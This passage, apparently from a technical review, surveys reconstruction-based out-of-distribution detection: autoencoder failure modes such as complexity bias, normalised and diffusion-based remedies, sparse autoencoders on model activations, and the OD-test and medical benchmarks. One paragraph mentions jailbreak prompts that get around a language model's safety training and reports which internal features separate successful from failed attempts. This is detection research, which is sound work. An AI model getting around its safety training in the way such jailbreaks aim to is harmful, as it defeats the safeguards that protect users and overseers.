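Stronger evidence comes from particle physics. The CMS Collaboration (2025), in *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*, trained an autoencoder to find semivisible jets, hypothetical sprays of particles in which some of the energy escapes as dark matter. The ID data were simulated jets from collisions that produce top quarks, with eight numbers describing each jet. When the autoencoder compressed these eight numbers to six, the AUROC was close to 50% for every version of the signal. Compressing them to five, four, three or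 two did not help.

The result depended on the choice of ID data. Earlier studies had successfully used autoencoders to separate semivisible jets from those of lighter quarks. Top quarks produce more varied jets, including the known jets most similar to semivisible ones, so a network that reconstructs all of them well also reconstructs the signal well. During training, the AUROC first rose and then fell back towards 50% while the error on ID jets kept falling. Stopping training at the lowest ID error, as is usual, would give one of the worst detectors.

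Copying mostly hides shifts that leave an input similar to the training data in form. Yamaç and colleagues tested this with photographs. They trained autoencoders on clean, high-quality images and treated degraded images as OOD, which makes every case a covariate shift:

| Degradation | AUROC, plain autoencoder | AUROC, variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 100% | 99.8% |
| Blur | 56.8% | 13.3% |
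| Rain | 44.0% | 79.1% |
| Underwater | 29.5% | 44.9% |

The plain autoencoder reconstructed clean pictures almost perfectly, with a typical error of about 0.0007 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. It reconstructed strongly blurred pictures nearly as well. The detector reliably caught only noise, so a developer who tested it on noise alone would wrongly conclude that it was perfect.

### Smooth and simple images

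The variational autoencoder in that experiment failed on blur for another reason. Its reconstructions lose fine detail, which adds a lot of error on a sharp photograph and very little on a blurred one. On the strongest blur, its squared error was nearly nine times lower than on clean images. An AUROC of 13.3% means that a blurred image had lower error than a clean one in about 87% of comparisons. The variational model was also a hundred times larger than the plain one, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the variational design.

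The CMS Collaboration calls this complexity bias, meaning that outliers simpler than the training data have low errors. A blank image is the extreme case. Zhou (2022) points out in *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* that a network without added constants outputs all zeros when its input is all zeros, so it reproduces a black image perfectly even if its training data contained none.

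Complexity may also explain why some digits in Denouden and colleagues' experiments made better ID classes than others. When the ID digit was 1, the AUROC was at least 99.8% at every width, even with a code as large as the image. A 1 is a single stroke, and nearly every other digit is more complex. The digit 8, which is more complex than most other digits, gave the worst result, 77.8%. For the chest X-ray classifier, complexity bias would mainly hide blurred, low-contrast or nearly blank images, not random noise.

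One remedy is to judge the score relative to the image's complexity. Serrà and colleagues proposed this in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-based Generative Models*, for models that assign each image a probability. They measure complexity by the size of the compressed image file and subtract that size from the model's measure of how surprising the image is.

The correction would have to be adapted for reconstruction errors. Suppose ID images compress to between 80 and 120 kilobytes and their errors average a tenth of that number, or about 8 to 12. A smooth image of 20 kilobytes with an error of 6 would pass any upper cutoff that accepts the ID images, but its error is three times the 2 predicted from its size. However, this prediction is extrapolated from images of at least 80 kilobytes. If the model makes some minimum error on every image, however simple,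 the correction would also flag harmless simple images.

### Familiar parts and ordinary brightness

An OOD input can also have a low error because it consists of familiar parts. *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (Havtorn et al., 2021) attributes the good reconstruction of OOD images to low-level features, such as edges and textures, that they share with ID images. A model that has learned to reconstruct these features can also reconstruct many kinds of images that were not in its training data.

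Yamaç and colleagues measured the effect on real digits. They trained on 4, 5 and 7, as Bouman and Heskes had, but used a larger code and added a second autoencoder that works on the first one's codes. They set a single cutoff for the image error using held-out images of those three digits, and it flagged 2% to 5% of these images, depending on the digit.

| Unfamiliar digit | Flagged by image error | Missed by image error and code error together |
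|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 2% |
| 0 | 95% | 4% |
| 8 | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 83% | 17% |
| 6 | 58% | 36% |
| 1 | 12% | 40% |
| 9 | 10% | 87% |

All of these are semantic shifts, yet the share flagged with the same cutoff ranged from 10% to 97%. This is probably because a 1 is close to part of a 4 or a 7, and a 9 resembles both. The second autoencoder helped detect the 1s but hardly helped with the 9s. It changed the codes of the 1s so that many came out looking like 7s, and the size of this change made them detectable.

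Training on more classes seems to make the problem worse. When Yamaç and colleagues trained a plain autoencoder on seven digits, with 1, 3 and 7 as OOD, the AUROC was about 70%, compared with 89% when they trained it on only 4, 5 and 7. The OOD digits also differ between the two tests, so the number of classes may not be the only cause.

In medical images, an anomaly can have a low error even when the model works as intended. Suppose the model replaces a lesion of brightness 0.55 with healthy tissue of brightness 0.50. If the model's ordinary copying errors are around 0.08 per pixel, the lesion's error of 0.05 is lower than that of the healthy tissue around it. A lesion with a brightness of 0.95 would stand out clearly. Meissen and colleagues examined this problem in *On the Pitfalls of Using the Residual Error as Anomaly Score* (2022), varying the brightness and texture of anomalies. The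 problem mainly affects unseen diseases whose brightness is in the normal range. More accurate copies of healthy tissue would help, and so might a measure that compares patterns as well as brightness.

### Reconstructing content instead of pixels

If familiar edges and textures hide unfamiliar content, a detector can reconstruct a representation closer to the content instead of the image itself. Zhou used the features that a classifier computes just before its output. These features omit much of the image's fine detail, so a small code can hold the information that matters.

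The change made detection worse at first. Classifiers tend to produce smaller feature values for unfamiliar images, and small values have small errors. Zhou shows why for ReLU networks. Within one of its linear regions, an autoencoder computes Γx + B for some matrix Γ and constant vector B, so the error satisfies

‖x − copy‖ ≤ ‖I − Γ‖ × ‖x‖ + ‖B‖

The limit on the error shrinks with ‖x‖, the length of x, so Zhou divides the error by ‖x‖. Suppose an ID image has features of length 10 and an error of 1, while an OOD image has features of length 1 and an error of 0.5. The plain error ranks the ID image as more suspect. Dividing by length gives 0.1 for the ID image and 0.5 for the OOD image, which reverses the ranking.

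Zhou tested the steps with CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs from 100 classes, as the ID data. The OOD images came from Tiny ImageNet and from LSUN and iSUN, two collections of scenes. The AUROCs were:

| OOD dataset | Image error | Feature error | Feature error divided by length | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 89.2% | 36.7% | 98.6% | 99.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 89.4% | 80.1% | 95.2% | 98.4% |
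| LSUN, cropped | 70.0% | 7.5% | 98.1% | 99.0% |
| LSUN, resized | 93.3% | 80.5% | 95.7% | 98.5% |
| iSUN | 89.4% | 82.3% | 94.8% | 97.9% |

The full method also reconstructs the features one layer at a time and uses the classifier's confidence, but most of the improvement over image error had already come from dividing the feature error by the length. Without that division, feature error worked far better on resized images than on cropped ones from the same collection.

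Zhou's abstract reports an FPR of 0.2% at a TPR of 95% on cropped Tiny ImageNet. That figure is for a variant with a reported AUROC of 91.3%, but the two numbers can't both be right, because an ROC curve through that point has an area of at least 94.8%. The version in the table had an FPR of 1.5%. The method also depends on a very confident classifier. Removing a standard training penalty to make a second classifier more confident lowered its accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 77% to 72%.

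*READ* (2023) keeps the ordinary image autoencoder but measures the difference between an image and its reconstruction in the classifier's features, then combines this with the classifier's own evidence that the image is unfamiliar. Either approach can detect only differences that appear in the classifier's features, and Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that some do not.

### Training the model to copy other inputs badly

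All of these remedies accept the autoencoder as it is and change the score. An alternative is to change the training, which normally puts no limit on how well a model copies inputs outside the data. Yoon and colleagues proposed the *normalised autoencoder* in 2021 for this purpose. It treats the reconstruction error E(x) as an energy and turns it into a probability:

p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Ω

Ω is the constant that makes the probabilities of all possible inputs add up to one. A model that copies too many inputs well must spread its probability thinly, and the training data then become less likely. Maximising the probability of the training data leads to this loss:

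loss = average error on training data − average error on inputs drawn from p

The algorithm draws these inputs by starting from some points and repeatedly moving them towards lower reconstruction error, adding a little random noise at each step. The points collect where the model currently reconstructs inputs well. If they collect away from the data, as at (3, 3) in the line example, training raises the error there.

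The CMS Collaboration found that this method was hard to train. The loss can fall without limit if the model keeps raising the errors of the drawn inputs, and eventually all the errors grew out of control. A modified loss, lowest when the two averages are equal, prevented this. But after about 4,000 passes through the data, the AUROC began to fall while the two averages stayed equal. The model had started to copy inputs outside the training data again, and this could not be detected from either average. Stopping at the highest AUROC would have required examples of the signal.

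The collaboration's solution was to measure how far the drawn inputs are from the training data, using the Wasserstein distance, the least total movement needed to turn one set of points into the other. The new method minimises this distance directly. The method's AUROC was highest when the distance was lowest, so developers can decide when to stop training by using ID data alone. It separated the semivisible jets well across the range of signals tested, where the plain autoencoder had done no better than chance, and it worked even with layers wider than the input. Training can take up to ten times as long as for the original normalised autoencoder. Each jet was described by only eight numbers, so the result may not carry over to images with tens of thousands of pixels.

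Yamaç and colleagues use artificial damage instead of drawn inputs. They damage a normal image s to get s′, and train the model to produce a copy ŝ that is close to s and far from s′:

loss = d(ŝ, s) + max(0, α × d(s′, s) − d(ŝ, s′))

Here d is a distance between images. The first part trains the model to repair the damage. The second penalises copies that are too close to the damaged image, and the required gap grows with the damage. On the degraded photographs, this raised the AUROC from 56.8% to 88.9% for blur, from 44.0% to 94.6% for rain, and from 29.5% to 96.7% for underwater images.

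The training damage included artificial blur and noise, so neither was wholly new to the model, although the test blur came from real motion. Rain and underwater scenes were absent from training, which makes those results more impressive. The gains were much smaller for semantic shifts, because artificial damage teaches a model to recognize damaged images, and an unfamiliar digit isn't damaged. With 4, 5 and 7 as the familiar digits, the same loss raised the AUROC only from 89.3% to 89.7%, and adding the second autoencoder raised it to 90.9%.

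### Flagging errors that are too low

Developers can also keep the model unchanged and flag inputs with unusually low or unusually high errors. This *two-sided cutoff* would catch the non-digit with an error of 0.014, since no training image had an error below 8.47. It would also help with the variational autoencoder's blurred photographs. Reversing a score's direction changes an AUROC of 13.3% to 86.7%.

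The extra cutoff uses part of the false positive budget. In the four-population model, ID errors have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and the options compare as follows.

| Inputs flagged | ID flagged (FPR) | Near OOD flagged | Smooth images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors above 13.29 | 5% | 44% | 0.01% |
| Errors below 6.08 or above 13.92 | 5% | 32% | 52% |
| Errors below 6.71 or above 13.29 | 10% | 44% | 64% |

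Adding a lower cutoff while keeping the FPR at 5% requires raising the upper cutoff, and the detector then misses about a quarter of the near OOD inputs it would otherwise catch. Leaving the upper cutoff unchanged doubles the false alarms. Far OOD inputs don't affect the choice, because all three rules catch practically all of them. A lower cutoff is therefore worth adding if smooth or blank images are a real possibility, but not if the main concern is an unseen disease.

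A cutoff that flags unusually low errors misses inputs whose errors fall in the middle of the in-distribution range, such as an X-ray showing a lesion of ordinary brightness. It also raises false alarms on the familiar images that the model reconstructs best. For the chest classifier, these might be the hospital's most typical X-rays, and a radiologist who checked one would find no reason for the alarm.

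## Reconstruction by diffusion models and of internal activations

A detector can flag high errors, low errors or both, but it can't catch an OOD input whose error is ordinary. Two newer approaches change what the model reconstructs, in the hope that fewer OOD inputs will have ordinary errors. In one, a diffusion model repairs an input that the detector has deliberately damaged. In the other, an autoencoder reconstructs a network's *activations*, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input.

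### Damaging an input and repairing it

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise from images. During training, an algorithm mixes each image x with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t × x + √(1 − ᾱ_t) × ε

The noise level t typically runs up to 1,000. As t rises, ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1, which leaves the image almost intact, to nearly 0, which leaves only noise. The network predicts the noise in the mixture. After training, it can turn a noisy image into a clean one by removing a little noise at a time.

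A diffusion model trained only on chest X-rays makes whatever it repairs look more like a chest X-ray. It should restore a damaged chest X-ray almost to the original, but a damaged photograph of a hand should end up much further from its original. The out-of-distribution score is the distance between the original and repaired images.

In a diffusion model, noise destroys information that the model then has to supply, as the narrow code does in an autoencoder. In *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection*, Graham, Nachev and colleagues (2022) point out that developers can change the amount of noise after training the model, whereas changing the width of a code means training a new autoencoder.

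### Light and heavy damage

The amount of noise is a second setting beside the cutoff, and a small model shows what it does. Suppose some property of an image varies between ID images along a bell curve with standard deviation a, and the detector adds noise with standard deviation σ. The best repair keeps only a fraction w of the noisy value's distance from the ID average:

w = a²/(a² + σ²)

If the noise is small compared with the normal variation, w is close to 1 and the repair preserves nearly everything, including anything unusual. As the noise grows, w falls toward 0 and the repaired value approaches the ID average. For an image whose true value is a distance d from that average, the expected squared error is (1 − w)²d² + w²σ².

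Now give each image a coarse property with a standard deviation of 10 and a fine one with a standard deviation of 1. One OOD image has an unusual fine property and another has an unusual coarse property, each three standard deviations from the average. The expected total errors are:

| Noise σ | ID images | Unusual fine detail | Unusual coarse content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 51 | 59 | 251 |

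Light noise more than doubles the error for the unusual detail but hardly affects it for the unusual content, while heavy noise does the reverse. The cutoff also has to change with the noise, because a cutoff of 3 would suit the light noise but flag most in-distribution images under the heavy noise.

*Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models* (2024) applies the same reasoning to satellite images. Its ID and OOD images share an overall structure because they are all satellite images, so the method looks for differences at low noise. For the chest classifier, a small nodule would likewise call for low noise.

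### Masking and repainting

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, hide parts of the image instead of adding noise to all of it. Their method, LMD (Lift, Map, Detect), works as follows:

1. Divide the image into an 8 × 8 grid and hide every other square, as on a checkerboard.
2. Fill the hidden squares with noise, and let the diffusion model remove it step by step. After each step, overwrite the visible squares with the original at the matching noise level, so that the repair has to fit its surroundings.
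3. Measure the distance between the original and the repaired image with LPIPS, which compares features that a pretrained network computes from the two images.
4. Repeat this ten times, swapping the hidden and visible squares each time.
5. Take the median of the ten distances as the score.

The median reduces the effect of an occasional lucky or unlucky repair. Liu and colleagues tested LMD on twelve pairs of datasets. MNIST contains handwritten digits, KMNIST handwritten Japanese characters, and FashionMNIST pictures of clothing. The AUROCs, with those of an ordinary autoencoder scored by squared error, were:

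| ID data | OOD data | LMD | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 60.7% | 51.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 99.2% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 50.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 98.5% | 2.7% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 91.4% | 98.1% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 87.6% | 98.0% |
| MNIST | KMNIST | 98.4% | 99.9% |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 99.9% | 100% |
| KMNIST | MNIST | 97.8% | 10.2% |
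| KMNIST | FashionMNIST | 99.3% | 89.6% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 99.2% | 80.4% |
| FashionMNIST | KMNIST | 99.0% | 97.6% |

The autoencoder's lowest results are examples of complexity bias, since house numbers are simpler than the photographs in CIFAR-10. LMD corrects this, but does somewhat worse when the house numbers are the ID data. It still scores only a little better than chance on the two pairs with the most similar images, which are CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with each as the ID data in turn.

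Much of the improvement on house numbers comes from the distance measure. When Liu and colleagues replaced LPIPS with squared error, LMD's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers fell from 99.2% to 15.5%. The repair itself mattered more for KMNIST against MNIST, where LMD with squared error still reached 83.5%, compared with the autoencoder's 10.2%. No measure was best for every pair of datasets. Comparing features from SimCLRv2, a network that learns from unlabelled images, gave a higher AUROC than LPIPS for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 (71.3%), but a lower one for CIFAR-10 against house numbers (97.0%) and KMNIST against MNIST (92.0%).

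The best mask also varied. Every checkerboard hides half the image, but a coarser grid has larger squares, so the model has to fill in larger areas at once. For MNIST against KMNIST, the AUROC was 92.3% with a 4 × 4 grid, 98.4% with 8 × 8 and 99.7% with 16 × 16. One large square over the middle of the image did slightly worse than chance, because it hid so much of a digit that even a plausible repair could look quite different from the original. With faces as ID data and assorted photographs as OOD, the larger masks did slightly better than the 8 × 8 grid, because faces are so alike that a model can fill in a large missing area. The best mask therefore depends on how predictable the ID images are, as well as on the shift.

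Liu and colleagues also tried adding noise at level 500 out of 1,000 instead of masking. The AUROC was lower on all three pairs they tested, but by no more than about five percentage points. They report only AUROCs and set no cutoff.

### Combining a hundred noise levels

Graham and colleagues use a hundred noise levels instead of choosing one. They reconstruct each image from every level and measure the error with both squared error and LPIPS. They then express each of the 200 measurements as a number of standard deviations above or below its average on held-out ID images, and take the mean. Without this conversion, the large errors at heavy noise would outweigh the small ones at light noise.

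With house numbers as the ID data, the model's reconstructions of them resembled the originals up to a noise level of 500 to 600. Reconstructions of OOD images began to look different after level 100, so the levels in between are useful for telling the two apart. Above about 700, the model mostly generated a new image regardless of the original.

They tested fifteen pairs of datasets. Averaging their published AUROCs separates the effect of combining noise levels from that of the distance measure:

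| Score | Average over 15 pairs | CIFAR-10 against house numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, squared error | 54.0% | 3.2% |
| Diffusion model, one noise level, squared error | 66.8% | 37.8% |
| Diffusion model, 100 levels, squared error | 71.7% | 40.2% |
| Diffusion model, 100 levels, LPIPS | 74.8% | 98.5% |
| Diffusion model, 100 levels, both measures | 79.5% | 97.9% |

Using many noise levels helped on average, and adding LPIPS helped more. The averages are low partly because eight of the pairs use flipped copies of the ID images as OOD data. The full method's AUROC was 50.3% on mirrored faces, which shouldn't count as a failure because a mirrored face is still an ordinary face. On upside-down faces, its AUROC was 93.3%.

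Averaging can weaken evidence of a shift that is visible at only a few noise levels. An image whose errors are three standard deviations too high at 10 of the 100 levels, and normal at the rest, gets a score of only 0.3. This effect seems to have been small in these tests, since leaving out the heaviest noise didn't improve the average result.

On medical images, the method's AUROC was at least 99.3% in every test, but each test compared one type of scan, such as chest X-rays, with other types, such as hand X-rays and head CTs. This suggests the method could help hospitals catch misdirected images, but it doesn't show whether the method can detect unseen diseases. The method is also slow because it runs the network 5,050 times for each image. Using 25 noise levels reduced this to 1,225 runs and lowered the average AUROC by only 0.6 percentage points.

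### Sparse autoencoders

A detector can also leave the input alone and reconstruct the activations of the network it protects, as Zhou's method does with a classifier's features. Several studies from 2026 use a *sparse autoencoder* for this. Its code has more numbers than its input, but nearly all of them are zero for any one input. If x is a list of activations, the code z and the reconstruction x̂ are

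z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz

where W, b and D are learned weights. A common training loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The second term penalises large values in the code and pushes most entries to zero. Some designs instead keep only the k largest entries. Each entry is called a *feature*, and ideally it is active for one recognisable thing, such as a spider on a web. Unlike an ordinary autoencoder, which limits the length of the code, a sparse one limits how many features can be active at once.

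An OOD input may have a high reconstruction error or activate an unusual set of features, and either can be used to detect it.

### Detecting unusual text

Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, combine the two signals in one score for language models:

score = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σ zᵢ ln((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here s is the median squared error on the training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples that activate feature i. For each unit of its strength, a feature adds 4.6 to the score if it is active in 1% of training examples, adds nothing if it is active in half of them, and subtracts 2.2 if it is active in 90%. The score is therefore high for text that the autoencoder reconstructs badly or that activates rare features.

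To get text that was clearly OOD, they trained a small language model on simple stories without typing errors, then added errors to the stories. When half the words contained an error, the average score rose about 8%, from 527.9 to 568.7. With errors in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped considerably with those of clean text. Shakespeare and modern poetry, which differ from the stories in style, also activated more features and had higher reconstruction errors.

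The overlap was greater for Llama 3.1 8B, a much larger model whose training data probably contained many typing errors. Errors in 80% of the words raised its average score by 11%. Yet errors in only 5% of the words cut its accuracy on a standard set of exam questions from 66.7% to 51.0%. The two tests used different texts, but they suggest that a shift can seriously reduce accuracy before it raises the score above a reasonable cutoff.

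Suresh and colleagues propose setting the cutoff either at a number of standard deviations from the average ID score or with a one-class support vector machine, an algorithm that draws a boundary around normal data. Neither method needs OOD examples, but ID and OOD scores overlap, so no cutoff can separate the two groups completely.

They also studied jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. Of the 100 features most closely associated with success, successful jailbreaks activated 10.2 on average and failed ones 5.3. This result doesn't show how well the general score would separate jailbreaks from ordinary requests, because it compares only jailbreaks and uses features chosen from labelled examples rather than reconstruction error.

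*Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) tracks the active features from one layer of a language model to the next instead of measuring reconstruction error. Its detector learns which transitions are normal from ID text alone, then flags text with unlikely ones. The tests used the Gemma 2 models and news articles on four topics, with each topic in turn set against the other three. On the smaller model, the AUROC ranged from 88% to 98%. FPR95 was 3% for one topic and between 41% and 51% for the rest, so even similar semantic shifts within one collection gave very different results.

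### Detecting unusual images

Two studies of image classifiers also train sparse autoencoders to reconstruct activations, then score images using only the active features. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) train one autoencoder for each of several layers. For a new image, they compute the cosine similarity between the active features at each layer and the average for the predicted class. The similarity is high when the same features are active in similar proportions. The detector averages the similarities over the layers and flags images with a low average.

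In *Sparsity as a Key*, Oh, Shin and Kim (2026) use only the 768-number summary that the classifier computes just before its answer. Their autoencoder expands this summary into 7,680 features and keeps the 128 strongest. To score an image, they take the features that matter most for its predicted class and compute the KL divergence between the image's profile of strengths on those features and the class's average profile. They chose the number of features and other settings partly by comparing results on the OOD test sets, which makes their results somewhat optimistic.

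The choice of layer matters in much the same way as the choice of noise level. Karmacharya and colleagues found that artificially corrupted photographs were easiest to detect in earlier layers and largely overlapped with ID images in the last one. ImageNet-R, which shows familiar classes with a changed appearance, was easiest to detect in the last layer. Both are covariate shifts, so knowing the general type of shift isn't enough to identify the best layer. Weighting all layers equally worked well overall. Some other weightings worked better for particular shifts, but choosing one requires expert knowledge or examples of the coming data.

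### Errors on normal inputs and ordinary activations

Reconstruction error is an awkward score for a sparse autoencoder because even normal inputs have some error, and part of it is systematic. If a feature should have strength a, minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2, so the λz penalty makes the feature too weak by λ/2 and adds λ²/4 to the squared error. If the features don't interfere with one another, a normal text that activates 40 of them has twice as much of this error as one that activates 20, so a high error may mean only that the text is complicated.

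Suresh and colleagues divide by the median error, which puts the error on a convenient scale but does not remove this difference between simple and complicated texts. Keeping exactly k features avoids the penalty, but an ID input that needs more than k will still have a high error. Karmacharya and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed k may be too restrictive for this reason, though their score depends on the features, not the error.

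Scores based on activations also share a limit of Zhou's method, because an unusual input can produce ordinary activations. Oh and colleagues found that when the classifier mistook unfamiliar nature photographs for plant pots, the photographs activated the main plant-pot features, only less strongly than real plant pots did. The chest classifier could fail more completely if it never learned to respond to the signs of pneumothorax. Its activations might then be almost the same whether or not an X-ray shows one, and no autoencoder or choice of cutoff could recover the difference from them.

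This can be an advantage with harmless covariate shifts. If the classifier is insensitive to slight blur and still classifies the image correctly, there is little reason to flag it. But ordinary activations don't guarantee a correct classification, as the pneumothorax example shows.

### Whether the kind of shift matters less

The two image studies allow a direct check because both measure misses at a single cutoff that accepts 95% of ID images. The table gives the share of OOD images missed when the classifier is a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. For comparison, it includes RMDS figures from Karmacharya and colleagues. RMDS is a variant of the Mahalanobis distance that uses no sparse autoencoder.

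| OOD dataset | Features from several layers | Features from the final summary | RMDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-Hard (near) | 83.8% | 82.4% | 85.0% |
| NINCO (near) | 47.8% | 48.1% | 46.9% |
| OpenImage-O (far) | 26.9% | 26.0% | 29.8% |
| Textures (far) | 20.2% | 30.4% | 37.6% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 15.2% | 17.8% | 19.8% |
| MNIST digits (far) | 3.5% | Not tested | 18.5% |

Sparse features mostly helped with far OOD images, which were already easier to detect. They barely changed the results on near OOD images, so the gap between the easiest and hardest shifts grew. A developer who tested the first column's detector on handwritten digits would expect it to miss about one OOD image in 29, but on SSB-Hard it would miss five in six.

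Diffusion models do somewhat better. With a suitable distance measure, they corrected the complexity bias on house numbers, which makes one upper cutoff workable for more kinds of shift. But they still detected near OOD less well than far OOD. With the same ID photographs, Liu and colleagues reported AUROCs of 61% and 99% respectively, so the best cutoffs for the two shifts remain far apart. Neither diffusion study measured how many OOD images a single fixed cutoff would miss.

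## Experiments that tune on one kind of outlier and test on another

An experiment that measures how well a cutoff works on a new kind of shift needs one dataset for training, a second for tuning the cutoff, and a third used only in the test. Early studies of OOD detection usually used only two datasets, so the OOD images in the test came from the same source as the tuning outliers. Shafaei and colleagues released a three-dataset test called OD-test in 2018 and revised it in 2019.

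### How OD-test works

1. Train the detector on a source dataset, which defines what is ID.
2. Choose the cutoff, and any other settings, that best separate held-out source images from one outlier dataset.
3. Measure the detector's accuracy on new source images and a third dataset, using equal numbers of each.
4. Repeat this for every compatible combination of datasets and average the results.

Because the two groups are equal in size, the accuracy is the balanced accuracy, and guessing gives 50%.

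Shafaei, Little and Schmidt's code for the test marks six datasets as possible sources: MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet and STL-10, a collection of larger photographs. Each source has up to eight outlier datasets: the other five sources, NotMNIST, which contains letters, and two kinds of random noise. The paper compares 46 pairs of datasets with 308 triplets. Four sources with eight compatible outlier datasets and two with seven would give exactly these totals. The two with seven are probably CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which share nine of their ten classes.

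One of the detectors was an ordinary binary classifier, trained to tell source images from tuning outliers. It was nearly perfect when the test images came from the same two datasets, but its average accuracy fell to 68% when the outliers came from a third. If it still accepted almost all source images, it caught only about 36% of the new outliers, since (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. The classifier had learned how one outlier dataset differed from the source, and other datasets differed in other ways. Shafaei and colleagues argue that a larger tuning set wouldn't solve this, because any set will lack some kinds of image.

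Every weight in that classifier depends on the tuning outliers, but the autoencoder trains only on source images, so an image's reconstruction error is the same whichever outliers the developers use for tuning. If the detector's accuracy on one target dataset changes with the tuning dataset, the change must come from the cutoff. Overlap between ID and OOD errors still limits the accuracy, but that overlap is the same for every tuning dataset. The same reasoning applies to the other detectors in OD-test that only put a cutoff on a score that tuning doesn't change. It doesn't apply to ODIN, because tuning also changes how ODIN computes its score.

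### A cutoff with two ends

Strictly speaking, the tuning outliers determine two numbers, because Shafaei and colleagues used a two-sided cutoff. Their rule flags an input with reconstruction error e if

(e − μ)² > τ

The detector accepts errors between μ − √τ and μ + √τ and flags all others. Setting μ to zero gives an ordinary upper cutoff at √τ. The two-sided rule was more accurate in the experiments.

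The extra cutoff can also make the detector depend more on the tuning outliers. In the four-population model, tuning on far OOD inputs sets the upper end of the accepted range at about 16 but leaves the lower end undetermined. Far OOD inputs never have low errors, so any lower end below the ID errors fits the tuning data equally well. Whether the detector catches smooth images then depends on a detail of the fitting procedure. Tuning on smooth images instead sets the lower end at 8 and leaves the upper end undetermined.

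The table shows the balanced accuracy for two versions of the rule in the model. In the first, the undetermined end of the range has no cutoff. In the second, the developers fix μ at 10, the average ID error, and tune only τ.

| Version | Tuned on | Errors accepted | Near OOD | Far OOD | Smooth images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One end open | Near OOD | Below 11.5 | 77% | 89% | 39% |
| One end open | Far OOD | Below 16 | 53% | 99.9% | 50% |
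| One end open | Smooth images | Above 8 | 42% | 42% | 84% |
| Centred on ID errors | Near OOD | 7.6 to 12.4 | 70% | 88% | 78% |
| Centred on ID errors | Far OOD | 3.8 to 16.2 | 53% | 99.8% | 57% |
| Centred on ID errors | Smooth images | 7.3 to 12.7 | 69% | 91% | 78% |

The rule with one end open averages 87% accuracy when the tuning and test outliers are of the same kind, and 53% when they differ. The centred rule averages 83% and 73%. Fixing the centre therefore lowers accuracy by about 4 percentage points if the developers guess the shift correctly and raises it by about 20 if they don't. Both rules use the same reconstruction errors, so the difference comes entirely from how much of the rule the tuning outliers determine.

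### OD-test's results for autoencoders

OD-test provides less evidence about real autoencoders than its design would allow, because Shafaei and colleagues don't say how much accuracy the autoencoder lost between pairs and triplets. That loss would measure the effect of tuning on the wrong outliers. They present the autoencoder's accuracy in charts and say in the text that it was almost perfect with MNIST as the source and fell quickly on more complex datasets.

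The fall on complex datasets could be due mainly to overlapping scores, which no choice of tuning outliers can fix. Two other findings also concern the score. Autoencoders that used cross-entropy had a higher average accuracy than otherwise identical ones that used squared error. Shrinking the photographs in Tiny ImageNet and STL-10 made the autoencoder's task easier.

OD-test's average over 308 triplets also combines transfers that should have very different accuracies. In the model with one end open, a detector tuned on near OOD is 89% accurate on far OOD, while one tuned on far OOD is 53% accurate on near OOD, and the average includes both kinds of transfer. Some triplets hardly involve a change of shift, such as those that tune on one kind of random noise and test on the other. Shafaei and colleagues recognise that similar tuning and target datasets can make a detector look better than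 it is, and they use every combination partly for that reason. Developers worried about an unseen disease would still need separate results for near OOD.

Every detector in the study used outliers for tuning. OD-test has a version for detectors that don't need outliers, but Shafaei and colleagues didn't evaluate any such detector, so we can't tell from their results whether a cutoff based only on ID errors would have done better on the third dataset.

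They concluded that none of the methods was ready to use on large images. That conclusion applies to the detectors and networks of 2018 and 2019, and better scores have appeared since. The three-dataset design is still useful because the cutoff can be badly placed even on a better score.

### The medical benchmark

Cao and colleagues applied a similar design to medical images in 2020. They ran four evaluations, each with different ID data: frontal chest X-rays, side-view chest X-rays, retinal photographs, and lymph-node tissue slides. In each evaluation, they tested unrelated images, badly acquired images and images of unseen conditions separately, except that they had none of the last kind for the tissue slides.

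For the frontal chest X-rays, they trained the classifier on 10 of the 14 findings in a public dataset and held back the other four. They then divided the OOD images as follows, choosing the tuning groups at random and repeating the experiment:

| Category | Groups of OOD images | Groups for tuning | Groups for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated images | 14, including digits, photographs, random noise and X-rays of other parts of the body | 3 | 11 |
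| Badly acquired images | Side views, X-rays of children, and two kinds of front-to-back view | 1 | 3 |
| Unseen conditions | Enlarged heart, nodule, mass and pneumothorax | 1 | 3 |

The tests included plain autoencoders, variational autoencoders, and autoencoders trained against a competing network. Cao and colleagues chart each detector's accuracy, but their text mostly describes the detectors as a group. Many detectors handled unrelated and badly acquired images adequately in the two chest evaluations and the retinal one. But on unseen conditions, no detector, including the autoencoders, was significantly more accurate than chance in either chest evaluation.

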